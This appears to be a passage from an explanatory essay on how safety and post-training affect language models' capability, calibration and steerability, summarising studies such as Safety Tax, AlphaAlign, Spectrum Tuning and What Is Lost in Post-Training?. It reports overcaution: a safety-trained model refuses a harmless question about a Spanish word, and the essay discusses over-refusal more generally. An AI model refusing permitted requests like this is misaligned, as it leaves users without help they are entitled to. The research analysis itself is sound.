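The restriction to 50 tokens gives the method its reputation for precision, but it explains only part of the small loss of capability. When Li and colleagues removed it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average on MATH500 and HumanEval fell from 45.5 to 43.2, whereas W-DOOR had lowered the same average to about 22. Most of the difference must come from something else, perhaps the tiny dataset or the student's training on its own answers rather than on text from elsewhere. The training also had little to change in some models. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell only from 3.75% to 3.54% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with a drop from 4.59% to 1.48% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

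Of the five tests, only AlpacaEval is relevant to the critics' complaint, and scores on it fell for all four models, including the one whose average rose. The drops are small, but the test is poorly suited to detecting large ones. It compares each model with Alpaca-7B, a weak model from 2023, which the tested model can still beat after losing a good deal of quality.

A small drop in a model's average score can hide a serious loss on one benchmark. Li and colleagues also tried ordinary preference training on equal parts helpfulness and safety data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score dropped from 96.0 to 68.8, but its average fell by less than 5 points because its mathematics improved. Half of the training data was about helpfulness, which is another reason not to attribute such losses to safety alone.

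### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. They used two versions of the data. In DirectRefusal, every train of thought is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model considers the request at length before it declines.

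| Version of s1.1-32B | Average of three reasoning tests | Tax | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.40 | | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 30.91 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.31 | 7.09 | 30.8% |

The tests cover competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). After DirectRefusal training, the model did worse on them than the ordinary assistant its developers built it from, which averaged 40.76. Training on 1,000 examples of a one-sentence thought may teach a model to stop thinking early, even about mathematics. But reasoning length can't be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off.

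Huang and colleagues suggest that the match between the training data and the model matters. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and training a related DeepSeek model on it lowered that model's GPQA score by only 1 point, but also made it only modestly safer. After training on SafeChain, a third model, LIMO, scored 8 points lower on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

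The researchers call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but only for the sequence they tested, in which imitation-based safety training comes last. They did not use reinforcement learning or mix in reasoning problems. They also did not test instruction following, so their results concern a different kind of loss from the one that bothers the novelist.

In one example, the researchers asked the model what "the f word" is in Spanish. The version without safety training worked out the answer, and their automatic judge marked it as harmful. The version trained on DirectRefusal declined, which counted as a success. Many people would call this a harmless question about vocabulary. A model trained and scored by this standard will refuse some ordinary requests because the standard treats those refusals as correct.

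### Paying the model for good answers as well

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, write that conventional refusal training "inevitably" degrades instruction following and that their method avoids this. They ask the model to reason about whether a request is safe and then answer or refuse. A program checks whether it refused. The model receives a reward for refusing a harmful request and an equal penalty for refusing a harmless one.

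Answers to harmless requests can receive a second reward. The model writes several answers to the same request, a reward model scores them, and each answer that scores above the group's average gets a bonus proportional to the difference. The bonus is zero for the rest, so a mediocre answer that complies still gets more reward than a refusal. Fewer than 200 steps of reinforcement learning made three small assistants much safer.

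AlpacaEval scores rose by 6.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 10.0 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All three finished on exactly 50.0, probably because each trained model was used as its own baseline. The original Llama, for example, would then have won 40% of comparisons with its trained version. The judge did prefer the trained models, but these scores can't be compared with AlpacaEval scores in other studies. The same Llama model lost 8.3 points on GSM8K, so this method also reduced some capability.

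There is less evidence for the claim about conventional refusal training. The main results include AlpacaEval scores for AlphaAlign and the original models, but not for the three rival safety methods. AlphaAlign also trains models to be helpful, because the bonus rewards good answers to harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues removed the bonus, general ability declined. Their result shows that developers can train for helpfulness and harmlessness at once, but it does not show the effect of harmlessness training alone.

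### Method, aim and the missing tests

The size of the tax depends heavily on the method. With the same 10,000 safety examples and the same Llama model, Sun and colleagues got IFEval taxes ranging from about 3 points, when they averaged the parameters of the models before and after imitation training, to about 50, when they trained a small add-on to the model through both stages. Part of this difference arose because some methods made the model safer than others did. The version with the smallest tax scored 77 on StrongREJECT, and the version with the largest scored almost 100. But plain preference training made Llama almost as safe as the latter with half the tax. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier work and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

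The timing of the training also seems to matter. Meta and Bianchi et al. mixed safety examples into the original tuning and saw no general loss. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard et al. (2026) intervened earlier, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text. After identical post-training, these models scored 0.61 or 0.62 on IFEval, against 0.62 without the documents, while their average on seven tests was 2 to 4 points lower. Their aim was different, though, since the documents showed AI systems declining to deceive people or seize power rather than declining users' requests.

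The aim of harmlessness training does matter when it determines what counts as harmful. If a user's request counts as harmful under that definition, as the question about Spanish did, no training method will help that user. A model that has lost a skill needs a different remedy from one that refuses to use it, and a single figure for the alignment tax doesn't distinguish the two problems.

Very few of these experiments test control in any detail. Sun and colleagues, *HARC* and Tice and colleagues report IFEval scores with and without the added safety data. Bianchi, Li and Zhang and their colleagues use AlpacaEval, which measures whether a judge likes an answer. *SafeEvo* (2026) measures usefulness after safety training with tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and sensible continuations of a text, and also checks for false refusals. None of these tests measures miscalibration or side effects,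 or would detect that a model had softened a fictional loan shark. Researchers could add such tests with fairly little compute, because the models are small and the versions before and after safety training already exist.

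## Steering base and instruction-tuned models with examples

People often steer a model by showing it examples of what they want. The novelist could skip the instructions, paste in a few pages of the loan shark's earlier dialogue and ask for more. The experiments that added safety data to finished models mostly measured control with IFEval and AlpacaEval, which rely on plain requests, so they provide little evidence about steering by example. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning often made them worse at working out from examples what a particular person would say or choose.

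### Drawing out an ability and overriding an expectation

Suppose a user shows a model three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth sentence in English only. The model can already translate into French, so the examples only indicate that the task is translation. Sorensen and colleagues call this capability elicitation. Base models depend on such examples, while an instruction-tuned model will usually translate when asked.

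Now suppose the user pastes in three of their own emails and wants a fourth in the same style. General knowledge can't tell the model how this person writes. The model has to start from an expectation of how emails usually sound and let the examples override it. This is what the researchers mean by in-context steerability, and they compare it to Bayesian reasoning, in which

new odds = old odds × how much better the evidence fits one possibility than the other

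If the model initially assigns a formal writer twice the probability of a blunt one, and the three emails are ten times more probable from a blunt writer, the odds become five to one in favour of blunt. If the initial odds are a thousand to one in favour of formal, the same emails reduce them only to a hundred to one, and the model will keep writing formally. A model can therefore weigh the examples correctly and still be hard to steer, because its initial expectation was too strong.

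### The Spectrum Suite

To measure this, the researchers assembled the Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Some tasks concern differences between people, such as survey answers, film ratings and preferences between two chatbot replies. Others use collections of interchangeable texts, like haiku or baby names, or random outcomes such as coin flips, card draws and samples from a statistical distribution. Each task has a description, a series of outputs and sometimes an input for each output, such as a survey question. Many of the roughly 50,000 sequences contain one person's answers, so a model has to infer what that person is like as it reads.

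The comparison covered three families: Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For each family, the researchers tested the base model and the instruction-tuned version that the developer had released:

1. They gave the model the description of a task and one or more examples.
2. They recorded the probability p that the model gave to the next real output, and converted it to a loss, −log p. A model that gives the real output a high probability has a low loss.
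3. They repeated this with more examples, up to a limit set by a prompt length of 1,024 tokens, and averaged the results.
4. Where the possible answers formed a short list, they also checked whether the model's own answer was correct, which gives its accuracy.

They tried three prompt formats with each tuned model and reported the best result, so an awkward format is unlikely to explain most of the difference. They also ran the procedure on eight ordinary ability tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, where the examples only need to draw out what the model already knows.

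| Measure | Comparisons | Tuned model worse | No significant difference | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on free text in the Spectrum Suite | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy on ordinary ability tests | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The published counts in the two accuracy rows add up to one less than their totals, too small an error to matter. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task similar to what developers train assistants on.

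The contrast between the first and last rows is the main finding. Tuned models had trouble specifically with tasks where the examples carry new information. If they were bad at using examples in general, or confused by long prompts, they should have done worse on the ability tests too.

Free text gave the most lopsided result, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A tuned model may give human writing a low probability because it has picked up a style of its own, though showing this would take separate evidence. Loss also measures only how probable the model finds somebody else's text, so it doesn't show how good the model's own imitation would have been. A low loss on the loan shark's old dialogue would be encouraging, but the novelist would still need to read the new speech.

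### The same answers, held with far more confidence

One task uses the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The model sees between one and 21 of a respondent's answers, on topics such as sports club membership, trust in the press and worry about a terrorist attack, and has to predict that person's answer to the next question.

A loss is easier to understand as a probability. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the respondent's real answer.

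| Model | Version | Loss | Typical probability of the real answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Base | 1.50 | 22% | 42.1% |
| Gemma | Tuned | 4.10 | 1.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen | Base | 1.74 | 18% | 41.1% |
| Qwen | Tuned | 4.35 | 1.3% | 40.6% |
| Llama | Base | 1.57 | 21% | 41.6% |
| Llama | Tuned | 1.76 | 17% | 39.4% |

Tuning cut the typical probability that Gemma gave to the real answer by a factor of more than 13, but its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, while loss depends on how much probability it leaves for the others.

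A forecaster who picks the right answer to 40% of four-option questions has an average loss of about 1.33 if she assigns a probability of 40% to her favourite and 20% to each of the others. If she keeps the same favourites but assigns them 99.7% and each of the others 0.1%, her average loss rises to about 4.15, although her accuracy is unchanged. Gemma's before-and-after figures closely resemble these.

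Calibration error supports this reading. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the model's probabilities into ten bands, compared the average probability in each band with how often the answers in it were correct, and averaged the gaps. A forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time has an error of zero. Gemma's error on the survey task rose from 0.015 to 0.223. Across the three model families and all five multiple-choice tasks held out for final testing, base and tuned models had almost the same average accuracy, but the tuned models' average loss was more than twice as high.

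On multiple-choice tasks, the damage is mostly overconfidence. Whether that counts as lost steerability depends on the user's goal. It matters little to someone who wants a single best guess about a respondent, but a lot to someone who wants a realistic range of answers or an assistant that asks about uncertain preferences instead of assuming them. Overconfidence can also make the model stick with a wrong first guess, as in the email example, but these averages can't show how often that happened, because a model that starts out overconfident and then updates sensibly could have the same average loss as one that barely updates.

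Overconfidence isn't the only cause either, because it doesn't change the top-ranked answer and so can't explain why accuracy fell in 35 comparisons. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger collection of about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. In all three model families tested, tuned models predicted individual responses less well than their base models. Their accuracy also fell, so the researchers concluded that more predictable output could not be the only cause. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but among Qwen's instruction-tuned models the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

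Binz and colleagues also tried describing each participant to the model by age, gender, education and similar facts. This made almost no difference to predictions of that person's responses, for base or tuned models. Base models may be easier to steer with a person's earlier answers, but a short description of the person may not work.

### Training on many outputs from one source

Sorensen and colleagues propose a different kind of post-training, also called Spectrum Tuning, which starts from the base model:

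1. Choose a task and collect several outputs from the same source, such as one respondent's survey answers or a list of countries in Asia.
2. Put the outputs in random order, each with its input if it has one.
3. Place the task's description at the front. One time in five, leave it out, so that the model has to infer the task from the outputs.
4. Train the model to predict the sequence, but count the loss only on the outputs. The model gets no credit for predicting the description or the questions. If the description is missing, the first output doesn't count either, since nothing in the prompt could help to predict it.
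5. Go through the data only once, so that the model has little chance to memorize it.

The model learns something different at each position in the sequence. When it predicts the first output, it has only the description. If the task is to name a random country in Asia, the next word could be Brunei, Lebanon or Laos, and a model that puts all its probability on one of them will usually incur a large loss. It does best by matching its probabilities to the true proportions. When it predicts a respondent's tenth answer, it does best by using the previous nine. The random order keeps the model from relying on the order of the examples.

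The researchers trained models on about 39,000 sequences and tested them on tasks from sources not used in training. Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy stayed level in ten, rose in three and fell in two. On free text, it matched the base model in 28 of 33 comparisons. Gemma's loss on the World Values Survey task fell to 1.36, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 26% for the actual answer, with a calibration error of 0.006. The method therefore improves the model's probabilities more than its choice of answer, as one would expect if the base model was already good at the task.

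The researchers also ran the same training on the developers' tuned models. This reduced average multiple-choice loss from 2.62 times the level of the standard Spectrum-Tuned models to 1.08 times, and restored most of the variety in the output. Ordinary post-training therefore probably hadn't destroyed the underlying ability, or at least a fairly short course of training could restore it. Binz and colleagues found something similar with Centaur, a model trained on transcripts of psychology experiments, which predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on new tasks. Post-training can improve this kind of control when developers train for it. The doctoral dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025) presents a system built on Spectrum Tuning that set a new best result in modelling individuals' subjective judgments.

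### How many different answers a model can give

A novelist who dislikes the first speech may ask for more, but this is only useful if the new versions differ. Sorensen and colleagues tested this with 22 tasks that have many correct answers and that a program can check, such as naming a prime number, a chemical element or a make and model of car. They drew 100 samples per task from each model and measured the share of samples that were valid, the share of valid samples that were unique, and the number of distinct valid answers, which they call the yield. If 80 of the 100 samples are valid but only 5% of those are unique, the yield is four.

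Given only a description, the tuned models produced valid answers more than 70% of the time, but only about 5% of the valid answers from Gemma and Qwen were unique, and about 30% of Llama's. The base models had the opposite problem, with less than 20% of their samples valid. Average yields across the three families were:

| Version | Description only | Three examples only | Description and three examples |
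|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-Tuned | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

No model could have averaged 100, because some tasks, such as naming a day of the week, have only a few possible answers. With only a description, the tuned models did better than the base models, which fits the earlier finding that post-training made InstructGPT easier to control by plain instructions. With three examples, the base models did better. They could work out the task from the examples and then gave a wide range of valid answers, while the tuned models kept repeating the same few.

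Raising the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities before it picks each word, makes answers more varied but also produces more invalid ones. The researchers tried eight temperatures between 0.5 and 10. Even with the best temperature for each model, Spectrum Tuning had the highest yield in eight of nine combinations of model family and prompt.

The advantage was less consistent when people judged responses to open-ended requests. The Spectrum-Tuned Gemma produced more distinct usable answers than either the base or the instruction-tuned model on 100 prompts from one collection, but did no better than the base model on 100 prompts from another. Many prompts in the second collection had precise requirements, such as "In five words", that the Spectrum-Tuned model often failed to meet.

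On IFEval, the base version of Gemma scored 0.44, the Spectrum-Tuned version 0.41 and the instruction-tuned version 0.81. For Llama, the scores were 0.30, 0.38 and 0.79. The instruction-tuned model is the better choice for a novelist who needs exactly 150 words and a fixed closing line, but the base model might be better for one who wants 20 different speeches modelled on a sample. The claim that post-training "reduces steerability" is therefore misleading unless it specifies the kind of steering.

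### Knowing the range without producing it

A tuned model may be able to estimate accurately how varied the answers should be. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of base and tuned models on 59 questions about economics from a survey of Americans. In one version of the test, the model answered repeatedly as a member of a group, such as Republicans or people with high incomes, and the researchers added up its answers. In the other, the model estimated what percentage of the group had chosen each option.

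Base models were better at producing the spread. On a scale where zero is a perfect match and one is no overlap, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo had an error of 0.274 as a base model and 0.427 after tuning. Tuned models were generally better at estimating the spread, with an error of 0.185 for the tuned Olmo and 0.223 for the base model. When the models played members of different groups, base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their true size. Tuned models roughly doubled those differences, so a tuned model asked to speak as a conservative tends to exaggerate how conservatives differ from other groups.

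This suggests a partial workaround. A user who wants to know how opinion divides can ask the tuned model for percentages instead of asking it to play a hundred people, though this won't help someone who needs the hundred individual responses. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models match human answers more closely on questions where people disagree, while tuned models do so on questions where most people agree.

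### Whether harmlessness training is responsible

Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with fully tuned ones, so their results are good evidence for the critics' first claim as it applies to steering by example, but very weak evidence that harmlessness training is the cause.

Results on several tasks count against harmlessness training as the cause. In one, the model predicts which of three flights a person will choose, given times, stops and prices, and tuning raised Gemma's loss from 1.32 to 4.06. In another, it predicts how well a chemical dissolves in water, and the loss rose from 8.4 to 12.9. In a third, the model draws a ball at random from an urn whose contents the prompt lists, and the tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen strayed much further from the right proportions than the base models. Training a model to be wary of dangerous topics shouldn't affect how it handles flights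 and urns. It might affect them indirectly, by making all of the model's output more predictable, but ordinary preference training could do the same.

Llama's results also count against the critics, because they suggest that harmlessness training doesn't inevitably produce overconfidence. Meta gave Llama harmlessness training too, but tuning raised its loss on the survey task only slightly and improved its calibration on the other four multiple-choice tasks. The comparison with Gemma and Qwen is imperfect, since tuned Llama did best with the plain prompt written for base models, while the other two did best with a detailed chat prompt.

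Sorensen and colleagues offer other explanations, though they didn't set out to test them. Instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to shift. Developers may train models too heavily on tasks with one right answer, or on particular benchmarks. Reinforcement learning may push a model towards the single answer that earns the highest reward, even when many would be acceptable.

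In one experiment, they trained base models in the Spectrum Tuning format on 3,900 sequences of ordinary ability questions, and separately on 3,900 from the Spectrum Suite. Given only a description, the models trained on ability questions had a yield of 12.7, compared with 21.8 for the others. Multiple-choice loss was the same for both. Training on questions with a single right answer seems to limit variety, but it didn't reproduce the severe overconfidence of the developers' tuned models. Binz and colleagues found the largest gaps in reasoning and language tasks. They suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the mistakes and shortcuts that make people predictable.

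Studies that follow a model through its training stages also suggest that there is more than one cause. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that a model's probabilities sharpen at every stage, from imitation of examples through preference training to reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. In one model family, that last stage raised the rate of confident errors by 37%. The program checks whether answers are correct and doesn't check for harm, so harmlessness training is an unlikely explanation for this increase.

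The training stage that narrows output most also varies. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely OLMo 2 models spread their probability over possible continuations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, imitation training reduced the spread by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. Neither study tested models trained without the harmlessness data, so that data's share of the effect is still unknown. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that models lose more steerability as post-training pressure increases.

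### Steerable models and safety limits

Spectrum Tuning includes no safety training, and Sorensen and colleagues say their models always try to follow the description and examples, whatever the content. If shown a few threatening letters, such a model would try to write another. The researchers consider this acceptable for their releases because the base models were already public and would do the same. They expect developers of more capable models to add a way to refuse, which they think is feasible but did not build.

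They also ask whether companies can offer very steerable models while keeping their safety limits. Nobody has yet shown that the two conflict in principle. For instance, the tuned models' overconfidence about flights and urns doesn't make anyone safer, and a developer could presumably correct it without making harmful output easier to get. But the researchers think that giving the single reply most people prefer in chat may be fundamentally at odds with covering the full range of good replies. If so, users would need separate models for the two jobs.

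For now, companies often keep their most capable base models private, partly because, according to the researchers, a base model will attempt anything it is shown. Users then can't switch to the version that might follow their examples more faithfully. A safety policy can therefore limit this kind of control even if harmlessness training doesn't reduce it.

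## Training a model toward one side of a value disagreement

Comparing base and tuned models can't isolate the cause of lost steerability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer ran a more controlled test. They trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, increasing the training pressure in steps and keeping everything else the same.

They measured two outcomes. *Default collapse* means a model gives the same view nearly every time when nobody asks for a particular one. *Steerability loss* means the model stops giving a different view even when the user explicitly asks for it. A model that suggests recipes with meat, but switches once it learns that the user is vegan, has a narrow default but is still steerable. Many developers would accept that default, but few would want the model to keep suggesting meat to a user it knows is vegan.

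### Questions with two reasonable answers

The researchers needed questions on which neither answer is wrong, so that a model's failure to give one of them would be due to the training. They used CDEval, a collection of 2,953 everyday dilemmas based on Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference. Each dimension has two opposite poles. In a dilemma about authority, for example, an employee who disagrees with a team leader can defend their own view or defer to the leader's experience. The other five dimensions contrast the individual with the group, planning with flexibility, competition with care, future rewards with present obligations, and enjoyment with restraint.

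The procedure was the same for every dimension:

1. The researchers set aside all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on the other five topics, for testing.
2. They trained one copy of the model toward each pole, using between 219 and 254 questions. With six dimensions, this made 12 runs.
3. At intervals, they gave the model the test questions with no view specified and recorded how often it preferred the answer from the trained pole.
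4. They then told the model to follow a stated principle "without exception", once for each pole. A question counted as steerable only if the model preferred the right answer both times.

They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to imitate the chosen answers. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini directly on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), and trained Llama by reinforcement learning with a reward model. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so "starting model" is a better name than "base model".

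### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a formula much like InstructGPT's, without the term for pretraining text. The algorithm maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − (1/β) log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

As before, r is the reward model's score and π is the model in training, but π₀ is now the starting model. This formula divides the penalty for drift by β, whereas InstructGPT's multiplied it by β, so a larger β here means a weaker penalty and more pressure.

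If training could set the model's probabilities freely, the best solution would be

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two possible answers, this becomes

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Suppose the starting model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and the reward model scores one of them 0.10 higher. That was the median gap in one of the study's reward models, for which 75% of the training labels favoured equal standing over deference to authority. Another, trained on labels split 55 to 45, had a median gap of about 0.01. The formula gives these probabilities for the preferred answer:

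| β | Reward gap of 0.10 | Reward gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 51% |
| 20 | 88% | 55% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 73% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

With a weak enough penalty, even a tiny gap makes the other answer vanish in practice. This is the correct solution to the formula and doesn't require any mistake in training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, where they show that a weak penalty tends to make the best solution itself concentrate its probability. ("KL" is the standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the drift penalty is of this kind.)

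The formula explains default collapse but doesn't predict steerability loss. It applies only to the prompts used in training, none of which told the model which view to take. In principle, a model could maximize the reward on those prompts and still follow every instruction to argue the other side. Whether it does depends on how training on one kind of prompt affects the model's responses to other kinds, which only an experiment can show.

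### What the training did

Imitation training collapsed the models' defaults within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, and steerability fell almost as quickly. Averaged over Llama's 12 runs, steerability dropped from 88% to 27% after 48 training examples and was 0.9% at the end of training, after three passes. By then the models preferred the trained side on almost every test question, whichever side the prompt told them to take. The final models also preferred the trained side 99% of the time on questions about work and family, which the training had left out, and steerability on those questions was about 1%.

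The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini are more encouraging. Defaults collapsed almost completely at every setting of β, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty (β = 0.5) and fell below 25% with the weakest (β = 20). A developer can therefore give a model a firm default and still leave users most of their control over it, at least on questions like these.

Reinforcement learning on Llama gave less tidy results. The share of questions on which the model preferred the trained side rose from 52% at β = 5 to 69% at β = 20 and 90% at β = 50. At low β, where the penalty is strong, the models mostly kept their original preferences. The effect of the reward gap roughly matched the formula's prediction. The run that rewarded deference to authority had a median gap of 0.42 and reached the trained side from β = 50 on, while the run that rewarded competition had a gap of 0.08 and reached it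 only at β = 200 and 500. Steerability declined at every β, and faster at larger values. However, these multiple-choice scores compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, and at β = 10 the models gave the two letters a combined probability of only 13%, so they would usually have written something else.

The researchers also introduced disagreement into the preference data by flipping the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. At β = 1,000, a 75% majority produced as much default collapse as unanimity (93% and 92%). The reward model had learned the majority's view as a general rule and applied it to most questions, including those with flipped labels. With a 55% majority, the figure was 70%, probably because those reward models scored the majority's side higher on only about two-thirds of the test questions. So a reward model trained on pooled ratings can turn a three-to-one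 split among people into near-unanimity, even without any data about harm.

### Answers in the model's own words

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but users rarely ask them. So the researchers removed the answer options, asked for a few sentences, and had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rate the position each response took on a scale from 1 to 7. In the figures below, 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the side in question.

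| Llama, imitation training | Lean toward the trained side with no instruction | Compliance when told to take the opposite side | Steerability in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.00 | 6.28 | 88% |
| After 48 examples | 5.54 | 5.94 | 27% |
| After 1,314 examples | 6.11 | 4.89 | 0.7% |
| Final models | 6.09 | 5.12 | 0.9% |

The default shifted a lot even though the training included no free-form answers. Steerability fell much less. Models that almost never chose the opposite side's option could still argue for that side in free-form answers, though less strongly. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form steerability stayed high for most of its training and declined near the end.

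A writer would therefore lose much less than the multiple-choice figure of 0.9% suggests. The gap may be partly because the training prompts and the multiple-choice steering prompts both open by describing a questionnaire about cultural values and end with a choice between two options. The models may have learned to give one kind of answer to that kind of prompt. A drop from 6.28 to about 5 is still a real loss. If the same happened to the novelist's loan shark, the speech would still be threatening, but less so than the novelist had asked.

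Free-form answers also complicate the claim that a weaker penalty causes more steerability loss. In the reinforcement-learning runs, free-form steerability fell with longer training but not with a larger β. The final models scored 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000, the reverse of the order expected from the multiple-choice results. The evidence is fairly consistent that more training reduces steerability, but the evidence about the penalty varies with the method and the test format.

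### "Can't" or "won't"

A model that doesn't follow an instruction to take the other side might be unable to tell which answer fits that side, or it might be able to tell and still not give that answer. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, they showed the model a principle, a question and both answers, and asked only which answer matched the principle. A model passed this test on a question if it chose correctly for both sides. They classified a failure to follow the instruction as a "won't" if the model had passed the test on that question, and as a "can't" if it hadn't.

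Most failures occurred because the model couldn't recognize the right answer. Llama's recognition fell from 76% to 11% during imitation training, and its steerability fell along with it. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognized the right answer but didn't follow the instruction, so unwillingness explains only a small part of the loss in steerability.

The researchers then tried to repair the damage by training the final Llama models only on recognition questions, for both poles, without any instructions to adopt a view. They also repeated the whole experiment with survey questions on which two groups of Americans hold opposite majority views. The groups were very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans for the political questions, and atheists and Protestants for the religious questions.

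| Questions | Stage | Trained side by default | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | Start | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| | After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| | After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Politics | Start | 50% | 46% | 13% |
| | After one-sided training | 93% | 31% | 33% |
| | After recognition training | 90% | 66% | 64% |
| Religion | Start | 50% | 42% | 14% |
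| | After one-sided training | 89% | 32% | 19% |
| | After recognition training | 89% | 78% | 78% |

The starting defaults are 50% because each figure averages the results of training toward each side. Before training, Llama gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions.

Recognition training made the models slightly more steerable on the cultural questions than they had been at the start, and most of them kept the default they had learned. The exception was the model trained to put tradition and present obligations first, which afterwards chose its trained side on only 35% of questions. Free-form steerability also recovered, although the judge rejected 13% of the answers as malformed overall, and nearly four-fifths of the answers in one of the 12 runs.

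This recovery makes it unlikely that the one-sided training erased the models' knowledge of the opposing view. After that training, they could also still argue for the view in their own words. "Can't" is therefore too strong if it implies lost knowledge. The recognition test may partly measure whether a model can set aside the answer it favours. Llama's starting score of 13% on the political questions supports this interpretation. Guessing at random for each group would score about 25%, so the lower score suggests that Llama often picked the same answer for both groups.

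The survey results also count against the idea that lost recognition causes lost steerability. On the political questions, one-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Even on the cultural questions, the starting models were steerable on at least 12% of questions they failed to recognize. The researchers don't claim to have shown a cause. They point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may help with the other.

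Still, the repair shows that further training on a narrow set of questions doesn't have to reduce control. Control seems to depend on whether the training includes both sides of the disagreement.

### Choosing the mix of views in advance

Recognition training leaves the collapsed default in place. To prevent the collapse, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer propose that the developer choose a target for how often each view should appear, for example half the time each, and add a second penalty to the reward formula. This penalty grows as the model's mix of views moves away from the target. Its weight is 1/η, so a smaller η enforces the target more strictly.

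They prove that the best solution to the new formula changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, it keeps the proportions that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce, so the model can still learn to argue each side well. In the simple case where all answers on one side earn the same reward, the odds no longer grow without limit as β increases. They approach

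target odds × e^(η × reward gap)

With an even target split, a reward gap of 0.10 and η = 1, the preferred view levels off at about 52.5%, compared with almost 100% under the ordinary formula. A large reward gap can still make the other view rare, but weakening the drift penalty no longer eliminates it.

The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, works from samples:

1. A language model judges which training prompts involve the disagreement in question.
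2. The model in training writes eight answers to each of those prompts, and a second judge places each answer on the seven-point scale.
3. The trainer keeps a running count of recent positions. An answer earns a bonus if its position has been rarer than the target and loses reward if it has been more common.

In each of two trial runs, the researchers rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target mix for another. One run rewarded competition and set a target for authority. The model's default probability of giving the competitive answer rose from 43% to 97%, and the distance between its answers on authority and the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24, where zero is a perfect match. The other run rewarded enjoyment and set a target for individualism, and the distance from that target fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Some questions involved both dimensions, so the two goals conflicted.

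The method matches the mix across all relevant prompts, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. The researchers haven't tested whether the method preserves steerability. A user who wants the less common view on a particular question would still depend on the model following an instruction to give it.

### What carries over to harmlessness training

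Harmlessness training also pushes mostly one way. When a user asks for help with a burglary, a developer wants the model to give the safe answer every time, even if the user insists. For such requests, default collapse and steerability loss are the purpose of the training. Critics worry that the effect spreads to harmless requests. For example, a model trained not to write real threats might become worse at writing fictional ones. This concern is more plausible because the trained views spread to work and family questions.

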